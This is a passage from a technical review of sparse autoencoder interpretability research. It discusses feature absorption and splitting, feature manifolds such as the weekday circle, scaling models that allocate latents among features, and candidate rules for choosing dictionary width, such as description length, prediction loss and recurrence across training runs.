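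Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report that average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. They caution that the measure relies on thresholds set by hand and that the tests on language models covered only first-letter spelling.

### When can two features keep separate latents?

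Dorrell derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty, assuming ideal activations instead of those an encoder can compute. For two latents with activations z₁ and z₂ and an angle θ between their decoder directions, consider the quantity

z₂ / (average of z₂) − 1

on all inputs where latent 1 is inactive. The value of −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of this quantity. The same must hold with the latents swapped. With more latents, the cosines between one latent and all the others form a list of numbers. With its signs reversed, this list must lie in the convex hull of the corresponding lists of normalized activations, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all.

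Sparse, independent features easily pass this test. Suppose each feature has value 1 on 10% of inputs. When latent 1 is inactive, latent 2 is sometimes inactive, which gives −1, and sometimes active, which gives 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. Every possible cosine lies between −1 and 9, so the two latents can remain separate at any angle.

Hierarchical features fail this condition unless their directions are identical. If latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors, latent 2 is never active when latent 1 is inactive, so the only available value is −1 and cos θ must be 1. Splitting avoids the problem by replacing the "dog" latent with a latent for each breed. Absorption avoids it by restricting the "dog" latent to dogs that have no latent of their own. In both cases, the latents are no longer active at the same time.

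Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a trained GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. An optimal dictionary cannot contain both a latent for dogs in general and one for labradors, so the absence of such pairs is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchy.

The convex-hull condition compares a dictionary only with slightly altered versions of the same latents, not with a dictionary that has an extra latent. This is the main reason the result for independent features seems to contradict the colour and shape example, in which a wider dictionary composes features even if they are independent.

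Dorrell gives a separate test for whether an extra latent can lower the loss. In the notation used here, it can if the error on any input is longer than λ/2. The L1 penalty leaves an error of λ/2 along the direction of each active latent. If two latents at right angles are active together, their errors combine to a length of at least √2 · λ/2, which is more than λ/2. Independent features can therefore keep separate latents when the dictionary has no spare ones, but once it has a spare, using it for a combination of features lowers the loss.

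A small λ weakens this incentive by making a composed latent less valuable relative to a latent for a missing feature. If feature values vary, a single composed latent saves less, but a wide dictionary can add latents for different proportions of blue and square, so variation may prolong splitting.

The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies it may not be the best one even at its own width. When values are evenly spread, the true directions in Anders and colleagues' data satisfy the condition, but rotating them slightly lowers the penalty.

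### A thousand latents for two clusters

Extra latents can lower the loss even when there are no combinations to represent. In an example that Shi and colleagues credit to Makelov and colleagues, each vector comes from one of two equally likely clusters in 100 dimensions. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, so the only features are the two clusters. At every penalty weight tried up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. The larger dictionary was constructed without using the sample, so its advantage was not due to overfitting and would remain with unlimited data.

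As a rough calculation, suppose the clouds have a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, so that a vector's squared distance from its cluster's centre averages 100. Two latents can cover at most two of those dimensions, which leaves an average squared error of at least 98. With 1,000 latents pointing in random directions, a vector's deviation from the centre typically has a component of about 3.2 along the latent that matches it best. Using that latent alone reduces the squared error by about 10, and the total loss by about 7 once the penalty is included with λ = 1.

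The extra latents therefore describe the spread within the clusters. Garfinkle and Hillar proved their guarantee only for small noise, whereas almost all the variation in this example is noise. The example proves that a preference for more latents need not reflect finer features, but we can't infer from it how much of the splitting in language models has this cause.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found that at least ten latents shared the information about which of the two names came first. These latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of sentences, and the sets had no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes whether these latents have different roles in the model.

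### Could the network store the combinations itself?

Some composed latents may correspond to real features, because a network could store combinations as well as their parts. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) contrasts a local code, which has one neuron for each coloured shape, with a compositional code, which has one for each colour and each shape. The local code needs more neurons but gives later layers more flexibility. For example, a later neuron could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

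No weighted sum of separate colours and shapes can give a black circle and a white triangle scores above a threshold while keeping a black triangle and a white circle below it. The two pairs have the same total score, because each contains black, white, circle and triangle once.

The same question arises for the latents that respond to "the" in mathematics or physics. Till reads them as combinations of "the" with a topic. According to Till, Bricken and colleagues suspected instead that wider dictionaries were approaching the network's true features, which might be even more finely divided. A network could benefit from storing "the in physics" separately, because a dedicated direction could make the nouns that tend to follow "the" in physics texts more likely.

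Better predictions alone don't establish this, however. A direction for "the" could raise the scores of nouns, and a direction for physics could raise the scores of physics words. A language model can add these increases before converting scores to probabilities, so physics nouns would score highest without a third feature. A separate feature helps only where the right prediction differs from that sum.

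Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing average activation vectors in four cases: "the" in physics, "the" in other text, other tokens in physics, and other tokens in other text. If the layer only adds a "the" feature to a physics feature, the first and last averages have the same sum as the middle two. Any difference between the sums is specific to the combination of "the" and physics. Researchers could then remove this difference from the layer. If the model became worse at predicting what follows "the" in physics but not elsewhere, that would be good evidence of a separate feature. The size of the difference alone would be weaker evidence, because nonlinear steps earlier in the network could produce a difference by accident.

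As a different test, Till proposes penalizing overlap between decoder directions during training to see whether the separate parts emerge. In a quick experiment in the comments on Till's post, adding such a penalty to a dictionary of 8,192 latents for a one-layer model lowered its reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at almost the same L0. Much of the overlap therefore seems unnecessary for reconstruction, but this doesn't show that the new latents were single features. In Anders and colleagues' toy data, similar penalties did not recover the true features.

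### What stops splitting in practice

An L1 dictionary can in theory keep splitting until it has a latent for every ray in the data, but in practice splitting stops much earlier, largely because of how researchers train the dictionary.

Finite data is one limit, because a composed latent becomes rarer with each attribute it includes. With eight independent attributes, each taking ten equally common values, a given full combination occurs on average once in 100 million inputs. The 300 million tokens used for the GPT-2 dictionaries would contain about three examples of each combination, which is too few to learn a latent reliably.

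Rare latents are also likely to die. When Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on ordinary web text, between 20% and 90% of the latents were dead, meaning they were active less than once per million inputs. Adding latents to such a dictionary may increase its width without causing any further splitting.

The encoder makes fine divisions difficult too. The "blue square" encoder described above works if every feature has value 1. If blue has value 2 in a blue circle, the same calculation gives √2 × 2 − √2 = √2, so the latent activates even though there is no square. In the discussion of his post, Till suggests that a one-layer encoder generally couldn't stop latents from responding to nearby directions when the vectors vary in length. Very fine splitting would then activate many latents at once, which defeats the purpose of splitting.

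Optimization may also fail to find the most finely split dictionary. Dorrell shows that the L1 problem has no local minima worse than the global minimum if the number of latents is at least about half the square of the number of data points. For a million activation vectors, that is 500 billion latents. Realistic widths are far smaller, so training may settle on a suboptimal dictionary, and the amount of splitting may depend on the starting point.

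A fixed L0 removes the incentive to compose features if it allows enough active latents. With two active latents, the six colour and shape latents rebuild every coloured shape exactly, so nine composed latents are no more accurate. With only one active latent, the six latents miss half of each vector's squared length, while the nine composed latents still rebuild it exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that BatchTopK dictionaries mix correlated features if L0 is too low and also learn mixtures if it is too high. They conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0. If so, these dictionaries are still under pressure to combine features. Allowing one active latent for each feature present may not be enough either, because some features may need several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*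 (2026) shows that if such a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active together, a dictionary can reach a low error only by splitting the feature.

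## What happens to the count if some features are continuous?

A finite list of features has finitely many combinations, so even a dictionary that composes features eventually runs out of new combinations to represent. If a feature varies continuously, though, a dictionary could in principle keep adding latents for ever finer differences in its value, such as the arbitrarily small steps between red and orange. If a layer represents a feature's values along a curve or surface in several dimensions, researchers call that curve or surface a feature manifold. In the additive model, such a feature contributes a point on its manifold instead of a multiple of one fixed direction.

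### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the latents of public GPT-2 small dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. In one group from layer 7, the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Two other groups also gave circles, one of the months and one of the years of the 20th century.

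Two unrelated features can also produce a two-dimensional plot, so Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A location, for example, might split into independent latitude and longitude, while dog breeds that each have their own direction would be parts that never occur together. Real features meet this definition only to a degree. When Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of latents on how closely they met it, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

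Some models also use the circle to calculate. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circle too but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a model may have the circle without using it for this task.

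It is less clear that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

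When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in seven steps. They also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. After they subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike, the days formed seven separate clusters with little between them. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle, but note that weekdays may be an unusual case because they are discrete themselves.

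If they are right, seven latents could give each day its own direction, and further latents would have little left to divide. Colour, temperature and age are more likely to keep dividing as latents are added. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curves or surfaces for all three in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the model's activations along those for colour and temperature, its answers changed smoothly. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes even for weekdays when they intervened close to the output.

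### Why one circle can take dozens of latents

The 2d construction described earlier reconstructs every point of a circle exactly with four latents, but two of them are active at almost every point. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty discourages this solution and that the dictionary will probably learn many latents in the same plane instead.

To calculate the incentive under an L1 penalty, suppose that the circle has radius 1, the latents are evenly spaced, and the two nearest to each point reconstruct it exactly. The average sum of activations is then 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. It cannot fall below 1, so the first few additions bring most of the benefit, but each further one still helps a little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points of such a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of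 feature manifolds*. The total loss, error plus penalty, fell gradually until the circle had dozens of latents, each active on a short arc, a pattern called tiling.

In practice, dictionaries represent a manifold with a mixture of overlapping, partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 latents per dimension. For each manifold, they added latents one by one, choosing the most useful each time, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the chosen latents explained. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so responded every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

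A count of latents would therefore include one continuous feature many times. How much this distorts the total depends on how many latents go to continuous features and how many to features the dictionary has not yet found.

### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. They adapt a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, in which a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data of very different sizes. In their version, a dictionary divides N latents among features. They assume that:

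- each activation vector is a sum of a few features, and each feature lies in its own subspace of one or more dimensions;
- each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, and its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace;
- the subspaces of different features are at right angles;
- training finds the best allocation.

They acknowledge that absorption breaks the second assumption. The third, taken literally, rules out superposition, so we have to read the model as an approximation for layers with little interference.

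The assumptions make the loss separable. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is present, nᵢ the number of latents that it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the average error and sparsity penalty for that feature when it is present. Then

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

If every feature is discrete, one latent does all that can be done for it. The best dictionary gives one latent to each of the N most common features, which leads to the power law derived earlier for discrete features. Continuous features differ because a second, tenth or thousandth latent still lowers the loss. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as a power of the number of latents, and that frequency falls as a power of rank:

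Lᵢ(nᵢ) ∝ nᵢ^−β and pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

When β is small, the benefit of tiling grows slowly as many latents are added, whereas a few latents provide nearly all of it when β is large.

One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to pᵢ · nᵢ^−(1+β). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from a low-gain feature to a high-gain one would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

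nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Common features therefore receive more latents, and the number per feature falls with rank until it reaches about one. Features beyond that rank get none. The number of features before this cutoff, D(N), is the number the dictionary discovers.

### Two regimes

Everything now depends on whether γ is above or below 1, or equivalently whether β is below or above α.

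If β is greater than α, the sum of i^−γ keeps growing as one adds features, so most of the latents go to the long tail of rarer features. D(N) then grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^−α. This is the favourable case, but D(N) need not equal N. If the cutoff is exactly one latent, D(N)/N approaches 1 − γ, or (β − α)/(1 + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 1, that is a quarter, so the width would overstate the number of discovered features by a factor of four. One would need to know both exponents to correct for this.

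If β is less than α, the sum converges. The most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and discovery falls behind:

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The loss falls as N^−β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as N^(1.05/1.5), or N^0.7. A dictionary 100 times wider therefore finds about 25 times as many features, while its loss drops by only about 21%. The allocation formula assigns about a third of the latents to the most common feature and about 70% to the ten most common.

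A single continuous feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues let only the most common feature follow the power law and made all the others discrete. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all tiled the continuous feature's manifold. They do not state β for this result in the text, but setting it to 0.05 and equating the gains gives about 2.9 million features.

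The same calculation for other widths shows how the gap opens. The middle column assumes that every feature is continuous and places the cutoff at one latent:

| Latents | Discovered, if all features are continuous | Discovered, if only the most common one is |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 | 3,500 |
| 1 million | 7,500 | 110,000 |
| 100 million | 190,000 | 2.9 million |

In the last column, the width is about 3 times the number of discovered features at 10,000 latents and about 35 times at 100 million. The width may still be smaller than the total number of features in the layer if many rare ones remain undiscovered.

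### Which regime do real dictionaries fall into?

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. They sorted the latents of two dictionaries by how often they are active and measured the slope between the 100th and 10,000th latents on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. If each latent were one feature, they write, this would imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

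That does not seem to follow from their own definition. If frequency is proportional to i^−(1+α), the slope is −(1+α), and the measured slopes give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α cannot hold for an infinite list of features, because the average number present on a token would be infinite, so frequency would have to fall more steeply somewhere beyond the measured range. Taken at face value, though, a negative α is below any positive β, which would put these dictionaries in the favourable regime.

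The slope is weak evidence either way, because latents that tile a common feature are each rarer than the feature itself and so flatten the curve. But suppose every feature had β = 0.05, α were 0.5, and the latents for each feature divided its occurrences evenly. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, frequency would fall by only about 11% between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. The measured slopes correspond to falls by factors of 14 and 30, so tiling this extreme does not fit Gemma Scope.

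Michaud and colleagues also mention a more speculative way to estimate α. If a language model learns features one by one as it grows, the exponent for its improvement with size should equal α. Published values of that exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. With β = 0.05, both would fall into the unfavourable regime, but a dictionary 100 times wider would capture about 92 times as many features in the first case and 37 times as many in the second.

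The value of 0.05 for β comes from artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalised ReLU autoencoders, each on points from a single hollow sphere of radius 1. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss fell with an exponent of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents and was still falling at 10,000.

When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about two latents per dimension of the manifold, as in the 2d construction. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. This would distort the count only mildly, since a circle would take about four latents rather than dozens.

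The encoder probably explains much of this. A latent becomes active when the activation vector's component along its direction exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold restricts a latent to points within 15° of its direction at distance 1 from the origin. At distance 2, the same latent is active on points up to 61° away, and at distance 0.5 it is never active. Latents therefore cannot keep their tiles narrow when the distance varies, which fits Till's suggestion about one-layer encoders. Dorrell's result, which assumes ideal activations, still favours one latent per ray in this case. The plateau may therefore come from simple encoders rather than from the loss, and a dictionary with a better encoder might resume tiling.

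Distance from the centre corresponds to a feature's intensity, and there is evidence that intensity varies in real models. In GPT-2's weekday group, Engels and colleagues found that the largest variation was in intensity, so the days form something more like a cone than a circle. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's representation moves towards the centre when a sentence could refer to either of two days. Michaud and colleagues regard varying intensity as probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not harm how real dictionaries scale.

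Loss curves cannot show which regime applies, because the loss exponent is the smaller of α and β in both. Gao and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.26 on GPT-2 small. This could mean that α is 0.26 and β is larger, in which case the number of features found grows in proportion to width. It could also mean that β is 0.26 and α is larger, for example 0.5, in which case a dictionary 100 times wider finds about 48 times more features. The comparison is approximate because the model's loss includes the sparsity penalty. In both cases, there could also be a few manifolds with a β near 0.05. Their contribution to the loss would shrink so slowly that a fit would treat it as part of the floor, much like the Gaussian noise that Gao and colleagues tested.

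A more direct test is to look for latents with close neighbours, which latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold should have. Michaud and colleagues calculated each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other in several Gemma Scope dictionaries. The values were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour above 0.97. In one such dictionary, with about 262,000 latents, every one of those neighbours was dead. Many of the surviving latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, and Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold there and then stopped.

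This test would detect dozens of latents on a circle, where 24 evenly spaced ones have neighbours at a cosine of 0.97, but it is much less sensitive to the spheres that produced the low β. On a sphere in seven dimensions, 1,000 latents in random directions typically have a nearest neighbour at only about 0.92, and it takes roughly 20,000 to reach 0.97. Bhalla and colleagues also compared several measures of similarity on the three latents that best represented each of three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. Measures based on which latents are active together identified the ones that belonged together, but cosine similarity did not. Nine latents are a small sample, but the result makes the absence of close neighbours in Gemma Scope less reassuring.

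Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows how often features truly occur or what shape their manifolds typically have. The evidence so far favours the milder regime, mainly because features vary in intensity, but it comes from toy spheres and a few dictionaries.

### Geometry across 68 layers

A much larger study approaches the subject from the other side, by asking whether the shape of a layer's activations predicts how its loss falls with width. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer they estimated a width exponent, the power with which the loss falls as the dictionary widens at an L0 of 50. On separate documents, they collected 50,000 activation vectors per layer and summarized their geometry in four numbers:

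- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary locally. The estimate uses the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours, which become more nearly equal as the dimension rises.
- Multi-scale curvature compares small and large neighbourhoods. A flat plane that fits a vector's 30 nearest neighbours well should also fit its 200 nearest if the surface is flat, so the measure is the extra share of variance that the plane misses in the larger neighbourhood.
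- Tangent variation is how far such a plane rotates from one vector to its neighbours.
- Heterogeneity is how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in the width exponent between layers, and 87% when Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer's exponent from the other layers. Layers with higher curvature had lower exponents, so extra latents helped them less.

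Both quantities change with depth, so Zaher and colleagues tested whether depth explains the whole relationship. They held out blocks of consecutive layers, dropped the layers next to each block, and predicted the held-out exponents either from geometry or from smooth functions of depth. In both models, each of the four geometric measures predicted the exponents better than every function of depth, so geometry carries information about a layer beyond its position. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other.

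The exponent is harder to interpret. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, too few to tell whether the loss keeps falling steadily or levels off towards a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted curves without a floor. At three layers of the 2B model, where more widths were available, the exponent from these fits fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. When they allowed for a floor, the exponents were nearly equal, at 0.38 to 0.40. In these layers, curvature predicted how high the floor was but had little to do with how fast the rest of the loss fell.

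Experiments on artificial data support this reading. Zaher and colleagues built 150 manifolds in 128 dimensions, varying intrinsic dimension and curvature independently, and trained TopK autoencoders on them with up to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Among manifolds of dimension 7 or more, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the loss fell, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, but a curved manifold bends away from the flat space that a few active latents span.

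In real layers, the two measures of curvature are too closely correlated (0.98) for such a separation, and all 68 layers come from two models of the same family. The amount of training also varied with dictionary width, so some of the apparent floor may be due to undertraining. The correlation is still a good reason not to compare feature counts between layers at a fixed loss. If two layers store equally many features, the one with the higher floor will need a wider dictionary to reach the same loss.

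The correlation also doesn't show that the latents are tiling continuous features. Zaher and colleagues measured the curvature of the whole cloud of activation vectors, not of any single feature's manifold, and a layer of purely discrete features could also have high measured curvature. Suppose that each token has ten such features, with varying intensities. Vectors that share the same ten features lie in a flat ten-dimensional region. A larger neighbourhood also includes vectors with other features, which extend into other dimensions, so the measured curvature is positive even though no feature is curved.

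## Can a stopping rule pick out the right width?

The reconstruction loss does not determine a width, so researchers have looked for another quantity that stops improving, or gets worse, once a dictionary is too wide. They have tried the number of bits needed to encode the activations, the network's own predictions, and whether a second training run produces the same latents.

### Counting bits

A wide dictionary can describe each activation vector with few active latents, but the dictionary itself takes more bits to write down, and so does naming the active latents. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the dictionary that makes the whole description shortest. For n activation vectors, with B bits for every number, a simple version of the total is

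total bits = N·d·B + n·L0·(B + log₂N) + bits for the errors

The first term accounts for the decoder directions, the second for the value and index of each active latent, and the third for the reconstruction error.

A team at Anthropic proposed such a rule in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* as a way to define features and count them at once. They estimated the information in the dictionary and in the latent activations from histograms with 100 bins, then plotted the sum against the error. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, the curve "bounced" when the dictionary had the true number of features. They wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

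Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported that the measure had not worked on their one-layer language model. Total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse the activations were. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active latents and a low error had less total information than sparser ones with a higher error. The team went back to a mixture of signals, including manual inspection and the number of live latents.

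The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues allow a rough test of the full formula. If the errors are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, halving the loss saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits per vector. Doubling the width adds one bit for each active latent, or about 43 bits per vector, so it shortens the description only if it lowers the loss by more than about 7.5%. The doubling to 49,152 latents lowered the loss by 9%, and the next doubling lowered it by only 6%. The shortest description therefore uses 49,152 latents, or 64 per dimension.

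The width that gives the shortest description depends on how many vectors the dictionary has to describe. At 7 bits per number, the dictionary adds less than one bit per vector when there are 300 million vectors. With one million vectors, it adds 264 bits per vector, and the narrowest of the eight dictionaries, with one latent per dimension, gives the shortest description. The minimum is also shallow. With 300 million vectors, the totals differ by less than 80 bits per vector across all eight widths, so undertraining of the widest dictionary could be enough to move the minimum.

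Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid the error term by fixing a permitted loss in advance. They train dictionaries of different widths and sparsities to reach this loss, then choose the one that gives the shortest description. They leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which become negligible with enough data. The description then takes at most about L0·(B + log₂N) bits per vector.

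They calculate that a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per number (B = 7), while sending the 768 numbers directly needs 5,376. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits, although their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures exceed 1,405, so the intermediate width still needs the fewest bits. But the comparison favours the 25,000-latent dictionary because it is the only one of the three options that loses information.

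Ayonrinde and colleagues ran their experiment on images of handwritten digits rather than a language model's activations. Among dictionaries with the same error, description length was lowest at an intermediate width, where the latents looked like pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had latents for small fragments of digits, and wider ones had latents close to whole digits. This is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit. The minimum also seemed to lie near the width at which dead latents became common, though they did not test this systematically.

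The choice of B affects which dictionary wins. Suppose that two dictionaries reach the same loss, one with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40, the other with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 30:

| Bits per activation | 4,096 latents, L0 = 40 | 262,144 latents, L0 = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 680 bits | 690 bits |
| 7 | 760 bits | 750 bits |

Two extra bits of precision multiply the chosen width by 64, because a wider dictionary uses fewer activations, and this saves more when each activation takes more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues round the activations as coarsely as the permitted loss allows, which came to about 5 bits for the digits. The precision therefore depends on the permitted loss, so the rule gives a width for each loss rather than a single width.

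Even with the precision settled, the shortest description can contain composed latents. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair. Suppose also that each latent has its own code. If the features are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95. If the features occur together on 5% of inputs, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.86, so the rule would count three features instead of two.

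A different code can reverse such a preference. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a code that records whether an input contains an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. This code always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and for other animals, so the general animal latent is kept. The count therefore depends on the code as well as on the layer.

Other versions of the idea cannot limit the width. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) measures the length of a description by the number of active latents and leaves out the dictionary's parameters. Bereska and colleagues use the sum of the activations instead. Under both measures, extra latents add nothing to the measured length until they are active.

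### Stopping when predictions stop improving

A dictionary may assign latents to patterns that the network stores but hardly uses. To count only the features that matter for the network's predictions, a researcher could replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and widen the dictionary until the predictions stop improving.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries to preserve the network's predictions rather than the layer's activations. Their end-to-end dictionaries minimise the difference between the network's original predictions and those it makes from the reconstructions, plus an L1 penalty. A second variant also has to match the activations of later layers, to discourage the dictionary from reproducing the predictions through computations the network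 does not normally use.

All the dictionaries for GPT-2 small started with 46,080 latents, or 60 per dimension. Braun and colleagues compared three that worsened the network's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Live latents per dimension | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 34 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 29 | 0.144 |
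| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 20 | 0.125 |

The last dictionary did the least damage and had the fewest live latents. If these latents were features, the same layer would have 20 features per dimension by one target and 34 by another. The smaller count is the better candidate for the number of features the network uses, but it still doesn't depend on the layer alone. Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduces the number of live latents and, up to a point, does little harm to the predictions. The L1 penalty also remains, so training still favors composing features.

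Reconstructions from dictionaries trained on predictions alone also produced much larger errors in later layers, so the network may have been computing its answer differently. Adding the later layers to the training target largely fixed this, and by the last layers the errors were about as small as with ordinary training. When dictionaries were trained on predictions alone, their latents also varied with the random starting point.

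The one sign of a plateau was that widening ordinary dictionaries from 60 to 100 latents per dimension did not noticeably improve the trade-off between L0 and prediction loss. The reconstruction loss of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries was still falling at similar widths, so predictions may level off earlier than reconstruction. At the plateau, predictions were still worse than the original network's. The plateau shows where widening this type of dictionary stopped helping, but the dictionary may not have captured all the layer's features by then.

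Stopping when average prediction loss plateaus would also miss rare features, for the same reason that stopping at a plateau in reconstruction loss does. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues in a forum note that a given change in predictions probably corresponds to far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. A large model might keep only 5% of its internal mechanisms and still predict the most common tokens roughly right. If so, stopping at the same prediction loss in both models would undercount features more in the larger one.

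### Scores that near-random directions also reach

Researchers also score dictionaries on how well people or language models can describe their latents, and on whether single latents detect or control particular concepts. One could stop widening the dictionary when these scores level off. Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to distrust this rule, using dictionaries that had little freedom to learn directions from the network.

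Their dictionaries had 32 latents per dimension and decomposed a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction throughout training. These dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Evaluation | Ordinary training | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
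| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still lets each latent learn a good deal about a feature without pointing directly at it. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

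Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions that could not move at all, a cleaner comparison. These explained only 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. But they matched ordinary dictionaries on detecting concepts at one level of sparsity, scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can raise this score, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance. If so, widening a dictionary could raise its score even if the new latents matched no feature.

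They describe their result as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. Still, we have no reason to treat a width at which the scores level off as the number of features.

### Counting only latents that recur

Comparing two training runs would expose near-random dictionaries. Suppose one latent from each run, held near its own random start, has turned as far as it can toward the same feature. Each latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, but the two have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other, well below the usual threshold for a match. A researcher could therefore train several dictionaries from different random starts and count only the latents that recur.

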